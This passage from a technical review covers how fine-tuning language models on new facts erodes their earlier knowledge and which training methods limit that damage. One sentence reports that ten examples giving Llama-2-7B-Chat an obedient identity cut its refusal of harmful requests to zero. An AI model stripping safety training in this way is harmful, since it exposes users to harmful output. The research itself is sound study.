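4. They tested it on the other half.

Each person's details were independent of everyone else's, so the retraining could not teach the model the test answers. A model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. But copies saved in the first 150 steps of training on the new people scored nearly 100%, and a copy saved at the end scored 96%. The model still had nearly all the facts and had temporarily lost the ability to use them to answer questions.

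Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. They found something similar with safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity reduced its score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

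The biography experiment is strong evidence that facts can survive a collapse in accuracy. But the model had learned those facts during 80,000 steps of pretraining, then trained for 62,500 more steps on answering questions about them. A fact learned from one short document in a few dozen steps may be much easier to erase.

Lost facts sometimes return without any retraining on old material. In Palit and colleagues' small transformer, recall collapsed under the common shift, partly recovered as the model continued to train on new facts alone, and then declined slowly. They trace the recovery to normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each internal vector to a fixed length. If the part specific to one fact has length 1 and the common shift has length 3, the whole vector has length √10, or about 3.2. Rescaling then leaves the specific part with less than a third of the vector's length,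 and the model can no longer recall the answer.

The same shift at first helps with the new facts by making the new kinds of answer more likely. It gets in the way once the model has learned which answer belongs to which subject, because the correct answer then depends on the parts of the model's vectors that are specific to each subject. Further training reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again. However, small changes specific to each old fact continue to build up and cause the later decline.

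This recovery also occurred in OLMo 2 1B when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen details. It did not occur when they were about real products and their manufacturers, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training never removes it. Removing one direction from each weight change still brought back most of the old facts. Real documents are full of such predictable patterns, so lost facts probably won't reliably return on their own.

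### Fast suppression and slow drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long stored knowledge can outlast the ability to use it. They used an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each sequence starts from one symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and after four levels of expansion the sequence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six alternative expansions, which work like synonyms.

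They trained small transformers on this language, deleted half the expansions for every symbol, and continued training on sequences that used only the other half. They then tracked two things:

- **Behaviour:** how often the model used deleted expansions in sequences it generated.
- **Internal representation:** how similar the model's vectors remained when a deleted expansion replaced a permitted one with the same meaning.

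The models' use of deleted expansions soon fell from about half to nearly zero, first at the lowest level of the language and last at the top. Their internal vectors hardly changed during this time, and the models could still read a passage containing deleted expansions and predict a permitted continuation almost as well as possible. That ability and the similarity of the vectors declined together, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

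Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how steps add up. If t Adam steps, each about the size of the learning rate η, all push a parameter the same way, it moves a distance of ηt. If their directions vary at random, most of the movement cancels and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore:

- **Steps in a consistent direction:** proportional to 1/η
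- **Steps in random directions:** proportional to 1/η²

In tests at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, the time needed to suppress behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time before the representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. A learning rate ten times lower therefore makes suppression ten times slower but the loss of representations a hundred times slower. Halving the rate and doubling the number of steps should produce the same suppression with only half as much progress towards losing the representations. This may be one reason why lower learning rates preserve more of a model's earlier abilities even when it learns the new material equally well.

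The slow decay might instead occur because training keeps lowering the scores of deleted expansions long after the model has stopped using them. To check, Luo and colleagues changed the training loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already far below the highest score. The model's use of deleted expansions levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. This supports the view that random variation between batches causes the slow decay.

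They then ran a similar test with natural language, training a model with about 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then on English alone. Well before step 100 of the English-only training, the model had almost stopped writing French. Its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100, when its vectors for real French sentences became more like its vectors for the same sentences with the words shuffled. Before that point, retraining on both languages restored French immediately, but recovery was much slower afterwards. An English and Turkish model followed the same pattern. In larger models trained on particular styles of computer code, output and representations changed on separate timescales only in some cases.

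Both main experiments removed something from the training data without adding new facts. New facts can also damage old ones directly because their representations overlap, and this can happen sooner than damage from random drift. When Luo and colleagues replaced the expansions at one level of the artificial language with new ones, the model first lost much of its ability to predict sequences and then had to relearn the structure level by level. The long survival times they reported may therefore overestimate how long facts last during continued pretraining on documents that introduce new information.

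### What would show that a fact is still there?

A convincing test of whether a lost fact is still stored must recover the answer without supplying it, and must fail on a model that never learned the fact. Zheng and colleagues' test comes close, because retraining on some people could not reveal the details of others. O'Neill and colleagues could run a similar test on their twenty facts by retraining a model on questions about ten of them and then asking about the rest. They could also train a classifier to read answers from the model's internal vectors, if they tested it on facts left out of the classifier's training and on models that had never learned those facts. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown the lost facts to be recoverable.

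Another approach is to teach the fact again and see whether the model learns it faster than a new one. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, did this with invented facts and full updates to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. One example says that the element of Myrorak, an invented name, is "zoridium". Zhou gave the model one of three training histories:

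| History | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak and zoridium in separate sentences, never linked |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

The control matters because a model might relearn a fact faster just from having seen the name and the answer before. The wrong history tests whether practice at answering this kind of question about Myrorak is enough to help. Zhou also measured the probability of the right answer only against the seven other possible answers of the same kind. This avoids the main weakness of whole-sentence probability, which familiar phrasing can raise.

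Each model then trained on a stream of new facts. After 100 steps, models that had learned a fact still gave the right answer slightly higher log-odds than the controls did, by about 0.4. That difference would raise a probability of 12.5%, which is chance among eight options, to about 17.5%. Zhou then retrained the models on the fact for up to 64 steps and compared their gains over the first 16. Models that had learned the fact before gained an average of 0.177 more in log-odds than the controls, with a clear advantage in all three runs. Models with the wrong history did no better than the controls, so practice at the question alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

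Something specific to the lost facts had therefore survived, but it saved only about 0.7 of a training step, or roughly 18% of the 3.7 to 4.0 steps that a completely new fact needed. The facts were only partly forgotten, since the models still slightly favoured the right answers before retraining, but adjusting for this did not remove the advantage. When Zhou trained more aggressively to make the forgetting complete, the gap between the histories shrank to about 0.09, but the model had stopped working properly, so its relearning speed would not have been informative.

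Slow relearning doesn't prove that a fact is gone. In Luo and colleagues' artificial language, relearning took longer the further fine-tuning had gone, even while the representations were intact, because training first had to undo the suppression. The model took longer to relearn expansions at the lowest level than a new model took to learn them. Relearning a fact faster than a matched control is therefore evidence that something survived, but relearning it no faster could mean either erasure or strong suppression.

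Predicting which facts will return is harder still. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested models trained to forget information. A measure of how accessible the information remained inside each model helped predict how quickly that model would recover it (the rank correlation with the number of training steps needed was −0.70). But the measure could not be used to confirm that any particular fact had been deleted.

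## Which changes to the training limit the damage?

The training loss covers only the new text, so researchers have tried to protect the model's other abilities by adding old data, restricting which parameters can change, and keeping the model's outputs close to what they were before.

### Replay

If old text makes up a share r of each training batch, a small step changes the loss on old text by roughly

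change in old loss ≈ −η [(1 − r)(g_new · g_old) + r (g_old · g_old)]

where g_new and g_old are the gradients for the new and old text. The first term does harm when the two gradients conflict. The second always helps. Suppose g_new · g_old is −0.4 and g_old has length 1. The old loss then stops rising when r is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%.

However, a well-trained model has only a small average gradient on its old data, so the second term starts out weak and grows as the damage increases. Replay therefore tends to limit the loss rather than prevent it. It also requires extra training. When replayed text makes up 29% of the training data, the model processes 1.4 tokens in total for every token of new text.

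In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) took a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens and trained it on 300 billion more, nearly all from the original sources. The only new material was a set of questions and answers, which made up about 10% of the mixture in their first tests. They averaged scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, coding, and mathematics in several languages.

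| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| Original mixture only | 51.5 |
| Mixture with questions and answers throughout | 53.4 |
| Original mixture for 250 billion tokens, then questions and answers added for 50 billion | 54.3 |

Saving the new material for the end worked best. But every run used mostly old data, so the experiment shows that this mixture is safe, but not how little old data would have been enough. Also, the aim was to improve the model generally rather than to teach it particular documents.

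Öncel and colleagues' models also got a good deal of accidental replay from repeated web pages. But replaying old examples doesn't guarantee protection. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, half the training questions concerned facts the model already knew, yet it lost about 15 points on other known facts of the same kinds.

Replay also becomes harder to manage as a model goes through more training stages, because protecting a chat model's existing abilities requires keeping suitable data from every stage.

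### Learning-rate schedules

Pretraining usually ends at a low learning rate, so developers must decide whether to raise it again at the start of further training, a gradual increase called a warm-up. In 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues combined a learning-rate schedule with replay to move a 10-billion-parameter model to a different kind of data. Parmar and colleagues, who used data similar to the original, found that every warm-up they tried lowered the average score.

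Starting the learning rate at 0.000045, where pretraining had ended, and decreasing it to a hundredth of that gave the best average score, 55.7, compared with 55.4 when the rate fell to zero and 54.8 when it fell only to a tenth of its starting value. Adding the questions and answers to the mixture once the rate had fallen to a fifth of its starting value gave 56.1, while using them from the first step gave 52.8. Some of these gaps are small enough that repeated runs might change the order, but the gap between 56.1 and 52.8 is substantial.

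Using a low learning rate when unfamiliar data arrives is consistent with the earlier evidence that gentler updates preserve more of a model's existing abilities. However, these schedules cover billions of tokens, and a four-step update on one document has little room for a schedule.

### LoRA

With LoRA's low-rank addition, a fixed weight matrix W becomes

W + s B A

where s is a scaling factor, and B and A are small matrices that share an inner dimension r, the rank. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a full update can change 4.2 million numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains 65,536, or about 1.6% as many. The usual summary of its effects is the title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

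In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested that trade-off under difficult conditions. They taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with each batch containing paraphrases of a single fact. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, by scoring the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1.

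The NaturalQuestions score fell by 89% after full updates and by 71% with LoRA. These are relative losses from a low starting point. When the researchers trained the same models with tiny learning rates, which changed almost nothing, the score stayed at 0.14. An 89% drop from 0.14 would leave about 0.015. The models still did well on questions about the new facts, so they hadn't simply stopped answering questions.

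The 89% and 71% come from runs with AdamW, a version of Adam. The researchers also tried plain gradient steps (SGD), which don't rescale each parameter's gradient. Two of those runs learned almost the same amount, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Training with plain gradient steps | New facts | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| LoRA, rank 128, learning rate 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
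| Full update, learning rate 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Full update, learning rate 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

When both methods learned similar amounts, LoRA eroded other abilities a little over half as much as the full update did, which is still far too much. Both methods learned more with AdamW than with plain gradient steps, and with AdamW both scored above 0.7 on the new facts.

### Why LoRA protects a model in some studies and not in others

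Here are the LoRA results from five studies side by side:

| Study | Training | Test | Result with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | One document per model | Mathematics, coding, instructions, general knowledge | No clear loss |
| Öncel and colleagues | Billions of tokens of web pages | Thirteen benchmarks | Little change, as with full updates |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 16,000 questions, half with unknown answers | Other known facts of the same kinds | 83.4% right, against 78.0% after a full update |
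| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 facts in sequence | General-knowledge questions | 71% relative loss, against 89% |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Twenty facts, each merged before the next | Mathematics, general knowledge, answer format | Fell from 81.0% to 62.3% |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers tested. LoRA looks best when the test has little to do with the training text, such as a programming test after training on one patient's records, and worse when the test covers facts similar to the new ones. Low rank protects those facts less, because even a rank-one update can disturb facts that resemble the one it adds.

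The amount of training also matters. One document may need only a small change to the weights, and each model in Rakotonirina and colleagues' study started fresh. By contrast, training on 1,000 narrow batches in sequence keeps changing the same weights, with no old data to counteract those changes.

Merging also removes the limit on rank. Each update after a merge starts with new matrices, and the changes add up, so twenty merged updates of rank 16 can produce a total change of rank 320. Still, low rank can't fully explain LoRA's successes, because the sequence of trivia facts caused heavy forgetting even though it didn't require a merge after each fact.

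One proposed fix is to make each new LoRA update orthogonal to the earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues found that this did not improve retention. A possible reason is that two orthogonal updates can still respond to the same input. Take rank-one updates whose A matrices are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For an old fact with the input (1, 1), both give a dot product of 1, so making the second update orthogonal to the first does not protect that fact. The second update would have to be orthogonal to the fact's input.

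### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues' own method changes far fewer parameters at each step and chooses different ones for each batch. It needs a model with a memory layer. In their model, the memory layer is a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value, that replaces the feed-forward part of layer 12 of 22. For every token, the layer compares an internal query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches for each of four separate lookups, and adds up their values, weighting closer matches more heavily.

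Training all the slots that a batch uses would still cause forgetting, because some of them help with grammar or other general work. The researchers therefore look for slots that this batch uses heavily but ordinary text uses rarely. They borrow a formula from document search called TF-IDF:

score of slot i = (uses of i in this batch / all slot uses in this batch) × log((B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of background batches, here 1,000 random batches of web text, and Bᵢ is the number of those that use slot i. If every background batch uses a slot, the logarithm is log(1) and the score is zero, however often the new fact uses it. If only nine batches use it, the logarithm is about 4.6.

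Each step then goes as follows:

1. The model processes the batch, using whatever slots it needs.
2. The training program scores those slots and selects the top 500.
3. The gradient step changes only the values in these slots, about half a million numbers. Everything else stays fixed, including the keys.

After training on the sequence of trivia facts with this method, the model's NaturalQuestions score fell by 11%, far less than with LoRA or full updates, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. Some of that advantage comes from the optimiser, since this method used plain gradient steps and the other two used AdamW. When all three used AdamW, the model still forgot less with this method, but the gap was smaller.

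The protection depends on which parameters are trained, not just on having a memory layer. When the researchers trained all the model's parameters, forgetting was severe, and training all the slots in use also did more harm than training only the selected ones. For the same number of slots, choosing them by how often the batch used them, without checking the background text, caused more forgetting. The background text has to represent what the model should retain. When the researchers replaced the web text with the trivia questions themselves, the model learned almost as well but forgot significantly more.

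They also tested the methods on documents, splitting the Wikipedia sources for 100 questions into 1,824 passages, rewriting each one with Active Reading, and training on one passage at a time. Sparse memory fine-tuning now updated 10,000 slots per step. Full updates and LoRA did much better than on single facts, probably because the text was more varied. All three methods could reach the same accuracy on the documents, but sparse memory fine-tuning did so with much less forgetting.

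The main drawback is that developers have to build the memory layer in during pretraining, so they can't simply apply the method to an ordinary Llama or Qwen model.

### Freezing parameters with conflicting gradients

Yang and colleagues, who traced forgetting to conflicts between gradients, turned their measurement into a training rule in January 2026. For each parameter, they compare the gradient for the new questions with the gradient for questions the model already answers correctly. They update the parameter only if the two gradients have the same sign, because then a step that helps with the new questions also helps with the old ones.

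These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU:

| Method | New questions learned | Old questions forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.8% | 21.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 24.2% | 20.3% |
| A-GEM, which removes the conflicting part of the whole gradient | 19.1% | 0.5% |
| Freezing conflicting parameters | 24.8% | 0.0% |

Freezing about half the parameters at a time did not reduce how many new answers the model learned. A-GEM preserved old answers nearly as well as freezing did, but the model learned fewer new ones, because A-GEM treats the gradient as a single direction and removes some useful changes along with the harmful ones.

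The result of zero forgetting is less impressive because the researchers measured forgetting on the same questions they had used to choose which parameters to freeze. A language model's old knowledge is far too large to list, so it is more realistic to choose the parameters using only some of the old questions. When the researchers did this, the model forgot the answers to some of the remaining questions, but 59–82% fewer than after ordinary training. This was also better than replaying the same subset.

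That makes it a promising way to use a small sample of old data. However, it requires computing a second gradient, and all these experiments used questions with answers. A document's gradient reflects style and common phrases as well as facts, so it may conflict with old knowledge in quite different ways.

### Holding the outputs in place

Self-distillation leaves every parameter free to move and penalises changes in what the model predicts. Kaplan and colleagues used it in three steps:

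1. They trained the model for one epoch on questions it could already answer, so that it learned the format.
2. They saved a fixed copy, the teacher.
3. They went on training the original on known and unknown facts together, with an extra term that compares its predictions with the teacher's.

The loss is

L = next-token loss + λ τ² × average KL(teacher ‖ student)

The average is over the tokens in the batch. The temperature, τ, divides the scores before the model turns them into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

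It may seem strange that a model can learn a fact while a penalty ties it to a teacher that doesn't know the fact. But the penalty doesn't forbid the new answer. For a single token with τ = 1, the loss is lowest when

student's probability = (target + λ × teacher's probability) / (1 + λ)

where the target is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. With λ = 1, the right answer ends up with at least half the probability even if the teacher gave it none. At τ = 0.5, if the teacher was certain of one wrong answer, the right one settles at about 63%. It is still the model's first choice. The training stops pushing once it gets there, where ordinary training would go on towards 100%, and a smaller push should also disturb other facts less.

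This worked much better than restricting the weights. The table shows each method at its best setting, on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Method | Unknown facts learned | Held-back known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
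| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on the held-back facts had peaked at about 93%. With self-distillation, it fell about 2 points from that peak instead of 15, while new learning was just over one point lower. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy with self-distillation ended 2 to 3 points below the level reached by training on known facts alone, compared with 11 to 12 points below for ordinary training. Self-distillation helped even more with facts that the small model had known less reliably, where accuracy ended at about 58% instead of 43%.

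With a weaker penalty, the model forgot more old facts, while a stronger one slowed the learning of new ones. Using the unmodified original model as the teacher gave the worst results, possibly because it had not learned the question format and the penalty made it harder for the student to learn it.

### Why penalties on the weights did less

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the most selective of the weight penalties. It adds

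penalty = (λ / 2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is a parameter's old value and Fᵢ is its Fisher information, the average squared gradient on old data. The penalty is largest for parameters that strongly affect the old predictions. The difficulty is finding data to represent everything a model learned in pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues had to estimate F from a sample of known questions. Making the penalty stronger raised accuracy on the held-back facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

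One argument against weight penalties is that they don't act directly on the changes that cause interference, such as a rise in the model's score for "Greece" on a prompt about Milan. A penalty on outputs does.

In another experiment that supports this, the penalty applied only to the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. Forgetting caused by training on the invented place names still fell from about 10 points to about 3, as it had with the full penalty. With 76 random tokens, it stayed at about 10. Training therefore needs to preserve the model's ranking of plausible answers.

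These tests cover only short answers to four kinds of question. The closest evidence about wider use comes from their experiment with ordinary instructions, where self-distillation reduced the loss of known facts from 7.4 points to 1.7. A judging model chose the resulting responses slightly more often (52.3% against 50.5%), but the difference is within the normal variation between runs. None of these experiments measures mathematical or coding ability after training on documents.

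### Training on the model's own words

Another approach alters the training text so that the model needs to change less to predict it. *MixSD* (2026) is based on the observation that human-written text contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, but only some of them carry the new fact, while the rest reflect the writer's wording. Ordinary training trains the model to reproduce both.

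MixSD has the original model write the training answers. At each token, the model makes two predictions from the same partial answer, one with the new fact in the prompt and one without. The next token comes from the prediction without the fact with probability λ (a mixing rate here, not Kaplan and colleagues' penalty strength), and otherwise from the prediction with the fact. For Adam Jacobson, either prediction could supply "was born in", but the one with the fact is much more likely to supply "the U.S." The model being trained then learns the finished answer with the usual next-token loss, without the fact in its prompt.

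The researchers compared this with ordinary training on supplied answers and with on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a copy that has seen the fact supplies better probabilities for every token. They trained three Qwen3 models on a small set of invented facts. Each cell shows recall of those facts, followed by the average of five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

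| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 56.5% | 0% / 82.6% | 0% / 72.2% |
| Supplied answers | 99% / 14.3% | 100% / 43.2% | 100% / 46.1% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99% / 5.1% | 100% / 60.6% | 99% / 61.8% |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 96% / 8.6% | 99% / 76.4% | 100% / 66.7% |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 100% / 39.9% | 94% / 74.3% | 99% / 70.0% |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97% / 40.3% | 89% / 77.5% | 97% / 72.4% |
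| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 71% / 36.1% | 85% / 79.9% | 73% / 70.8% |

In the two larger models, having the model write the answers with the fact in view (λ = 0) recovered most of the lost ability. In the smallest model this didn't help, but mixing in uninformed tokens, which are predicted without the fact in view, did. The drawback of mixing appears at λ = 0.7, probably because the uninformed prediction too often supplies the key word.

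The best rate depends on the task. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned invented operations on digits, it scored 89.1% on new examples at λ = 0.3 but only 52.0% at 0.5. On-policy self-distillation, which did poorly on the invented facts in the table above, did much better on this task. For the smallest model, it matched MixSD on general abilities and learned more.

Recall here covers only the questions used in training, so it doesn't show whether the models could use the facts in other ways.

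After training on supplied answers for a larger set of invented facts, about half of the smallest model's wrong MMLU answers contained invented names from the training data, and nearly all the others were short answers in the training format with no reasoning. Almost none were ordinary mistakes, compared with at least 71% after training with MixSD. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge came from the model giving the wrong kind of answer, which fits the evidence that lost abilities can sometimes be recovered.

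*MixSD* also tests how well the distance and direction of the weight changes predict forgetting. Distance alone hardly predicted it, with correlations from 0.02 to 0.34 in the three models. Forgetting correlated more strongly, at 0.56 to 0.82, with how much each change affected parameters with high Fisher information, relative to a random change of the same size.

EWC did little in two other studies, even though it penalises exactly those changes. The choice of old data may explain why. MixSD calculated Fisher information from the same five benchmarks it used to measure forgetting, so its measure reflected the abilities at risk much better than one based on Kaplan and colleagues' sample of known questions. It would be useful to test an EWC penalty built from those benchmarks, though it would protect only the abilities they cover.

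*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related on-policy method. As Kaplan and colleagues describe it, the teacher's prompt contains an expert's demonstration, and the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for the student's own responses. This passes on a new behaviour, whereas Kaplan and colleagues use a teacher with no new knowledge to preserve what the model had already learned.

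### Reinforcement learning with a supplied answer

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, and earlier work found that it caused less forgetting than training on supplied answers. But it is poorly suited to teaching new facts. If the model was never trained on text about Adam Jacobson, it may name the wrong birthplace on every attempt, leaving no correct answer to reinforce.

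Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, deal with this by adding a correct answer to each group of attempts. They first train the model on simple questions taken from each sentence of a document. The model then writes a more varied set of questions and answers with the document in view. In the last stage, it tries each of these questions eight times without the document, and the supplied answer joins the group as a ninth attempt. Each attempt's influence is

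advantage = its reward − average reward in the group

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then when all eight attempts fail, the supplied answer has an advantage of 8/9 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/9. Once all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops.

On invented changes to encyclopedia articles, this method gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model an average score of 43.7%. Ordinary training on the same varied questions gave 19.4%, and reinforcement learning without the supplied answer gave 14.2%. The gain was mostly in using facts rather than recalling them. On a second test, with articles about unfamiliar subjects, the Self-Tuning method scored slightly higher on single facts (54.5% against 52.5%) but much lower on questions that required inference (7.1% against 31.7%). Training the other methods for up to 50 epochs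 did not close the gap. The drawback is the repeated sampling, which takes more computation as the model and the number of documents grow.

Hou and colleagues did not measure general abilities or test a second round of updates, so we don't know whether their method limits forgetting. They did include a penalty that keeps the model's outputs near those of a reference model, and its strength of 5, compared with a typical 0.01 to 0.1, should help. But when the model doesn't know a fact, nearly all the useful signal comes from the supplied answer. The method is then close to ordinary training, so it may not have the lower forgetting that other studies found with reinforcement learning.

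## How can the baseline be compared fairly with other methods?

Liu and colleagues compared continued pretraining with four other ways to give a model a new fact. The simplest is to put the text in the prompt. The other three, MEMIT, MEND and PropMEND, change the model's weights, but each needs preparation that continued pretraining does not.

### How the other methods work

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to write thousands of facts into a band of feed-forward layers at once. It has two steps:

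1. For each fact, the program searches for a change to the model's internal vector at the last token of the subject's name that makes the model give the new answer. The weights stay fixed, and the program puts random text before the prompt so that the change works in more than one context.
2. Starting with the lowest layer in the band, the program changes one matrix per layer so that the layers together produce the new vectors.

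The change to each matrix is

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the new subjects' keys, R holds the outputs still missing for them, and C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. R Kᵀ is a sum of outer products, as in a gradient step, and the inverse shrinks the parts of the update that would alter the outputs for many ordinary inputs. For a single fact with key k, the matrix makes s / (1 + s) of the wanted change, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. For example, s might be 9 if ordinary text rarely uses the key's direction, which gives 90% of the change, or 0.25 if ordinary text uses it heavily, which gives 20%.

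MEND trains a second network to alter the gradient. For one token, the gradient is d hᵀ, so this network can take d and h as input and return altered versions of both. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, it handles 4,096 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The network learns from practice edits. After each one, training rewards correct answers to a paraphrase of the edited question and penalises any change in the edited model's predictions on an unrelated question.

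PropMEND makes two changes to MEND. It starts from the same gradient as continued pretraining, the next-token gradient of the whole text, and it trains on propagation questions instead of paraphrases. For example, after a practice update on a text like Adam Jacobson's biography, the edited model has to name the currency of the country where he was born. The second network learns to turn an ordinary gradient into one that lets the model use the fact.

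### What the scores show

These are the results for the small Llama model on RippleEdit:

| Method | Verbatim efficacy | Non-verbatim efficacy | Non-verbatim specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Text in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Full update | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT, with Wikipedia statistics | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND, standard settings | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
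| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

PropMEND matched the full update on verbatim questions and matched the prompt on non-verbatim ones. Its specificity score was also higher than the untrained model's, and preserving old knowledge can't explain that increase. The second network had been trained on 3,686 other RippleEdit facts and their questions, including specificity questions, so it probably also made the model better at this kind of test.

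Prompting did much worse than the full update on verbatim questions, even though the prompt contained the answer. Part of the gap may arise because the fully updated model tends to repeat the new name. The small model also seems to be poor at using its prompt. On Controlled RippleEdit, prompting had an efficacy of 38.1% with this model, 63.1% with the Qwen model and 66.1% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. A method that beats prompting with this model may therefore not beat it with a model that uses its prompt better.

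Controlled RippleEdit also shows how much PropMEND depends on practice. The table gives efficacy for the Qwen model, according to whether the second network had practised on the well-known entities and relations in the questions:

| Method | Both practised | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Text in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
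| Full update | 12.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MEMIT, with Wikipedia statistics | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| MEND, standard settings | 12.3% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |

PropMEND's lead over the full update fell from 52 points to 6.5 when both were new. In that case, PropMEND also lowered specificity from 91.1% to 85.8%, while MEMIT kept it at 90.3%. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the second network from 163 million to 3.4 billion parameters and the practice set from 4,000 to 30,000 texts, efficacy rose to 98.5% where the network had practised on both, but only to 17.8% where both were new.

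The practice questions seem to matter more than the second network. In a version of PropMEND that changed only layers 18 to 22, replacing the propagation questions with paraphrases cut efficacy from 56.7% to 10.6%. A fairer baseline would therefore first train the model on the same 4,000 practice texts and their questions, then continue pretraining on the new text. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments suggest this could help, since training on questions about some people made their model better at answering questions about others.

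### What the methods cost

Liu and colleagues measured the memory and time the Qwen model needed for 50 examples. Without any update, the model used 6,763 MiB of memory (a MiB is about a million bytes) and took 61 seconds to answer the questions.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 20 MiB | 4 seconds less |
| Full update | 25,160 MiB | 1,442 seconds |
| MEMIT | 4,966 MiB | 1,059 seconds |
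| MEND, layers 18 to 22 | 8,747 MiB | 111 seconds |
| PropMEND | 10,217 MiB | 102 seconds |

The full update needs the most memory because training with Adam stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter it updates. Updating only the middle-upper layers should need much less, but the study did not measure memory use.

PropMEND took about 2 extra seconds per text, and the full update took about 29. But training the second network typically took around 10 hours, and sometimes as little as 4. Assuming the same hardware throughout, PropMEND saves about 27 seconds per text, so it would need to process about 1,340 texts to make up for 10 hours of training, or about 540 to make up for 4.

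Still, 29 seconds is a long time for four gradient steps on three sentences. Much of it may be overhead, such as restoring the original model before each new text. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), full updates to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters took only about 0.2 seconds per fact, because the researchers trained on 3,000 facts together. The hardware and data differed, but a gap this large suggests that the time the baseline takes depends heavily on how researchers run it.

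### How a baseline can look weaker than it is

The learning rate is the easiest setting to neglect. Liu and colleagues started both versions of continued pretraining at 0.00001 and report no search for a better rate, while PropMEND learned its own step size for each weight matrix. Öncel and colleagues found that the best rate can differ thirtyfold between models, so a rate chosen without a search may be far from the best. A higher rate might have taught the model more, but it might also have done more damage to its other abilities.

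The order of training can matter even more. Yang and colleagues found that studies of knowledge editing often train on one fact until the model has memorised it, then move on to the next and never return. Ordinary fine-tuning makes several passes through the whole dataset. They compared the two orders on 1,000 question-answer pairs, one pair at a time in both cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose general abilities averaged 57.3% beforehand, they report:

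| Training | Trained questions right | Reworded questions right | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward layer, one fact after another | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3% |
| One feed-forward layer, repeated passes | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| AdaLoRA (a form of LoRA), one fact after another | 3.8% | 3.3% | 44.8% |
| AdaLoRA, repeated passes | 90.5% | 69.7% | 49.9% |

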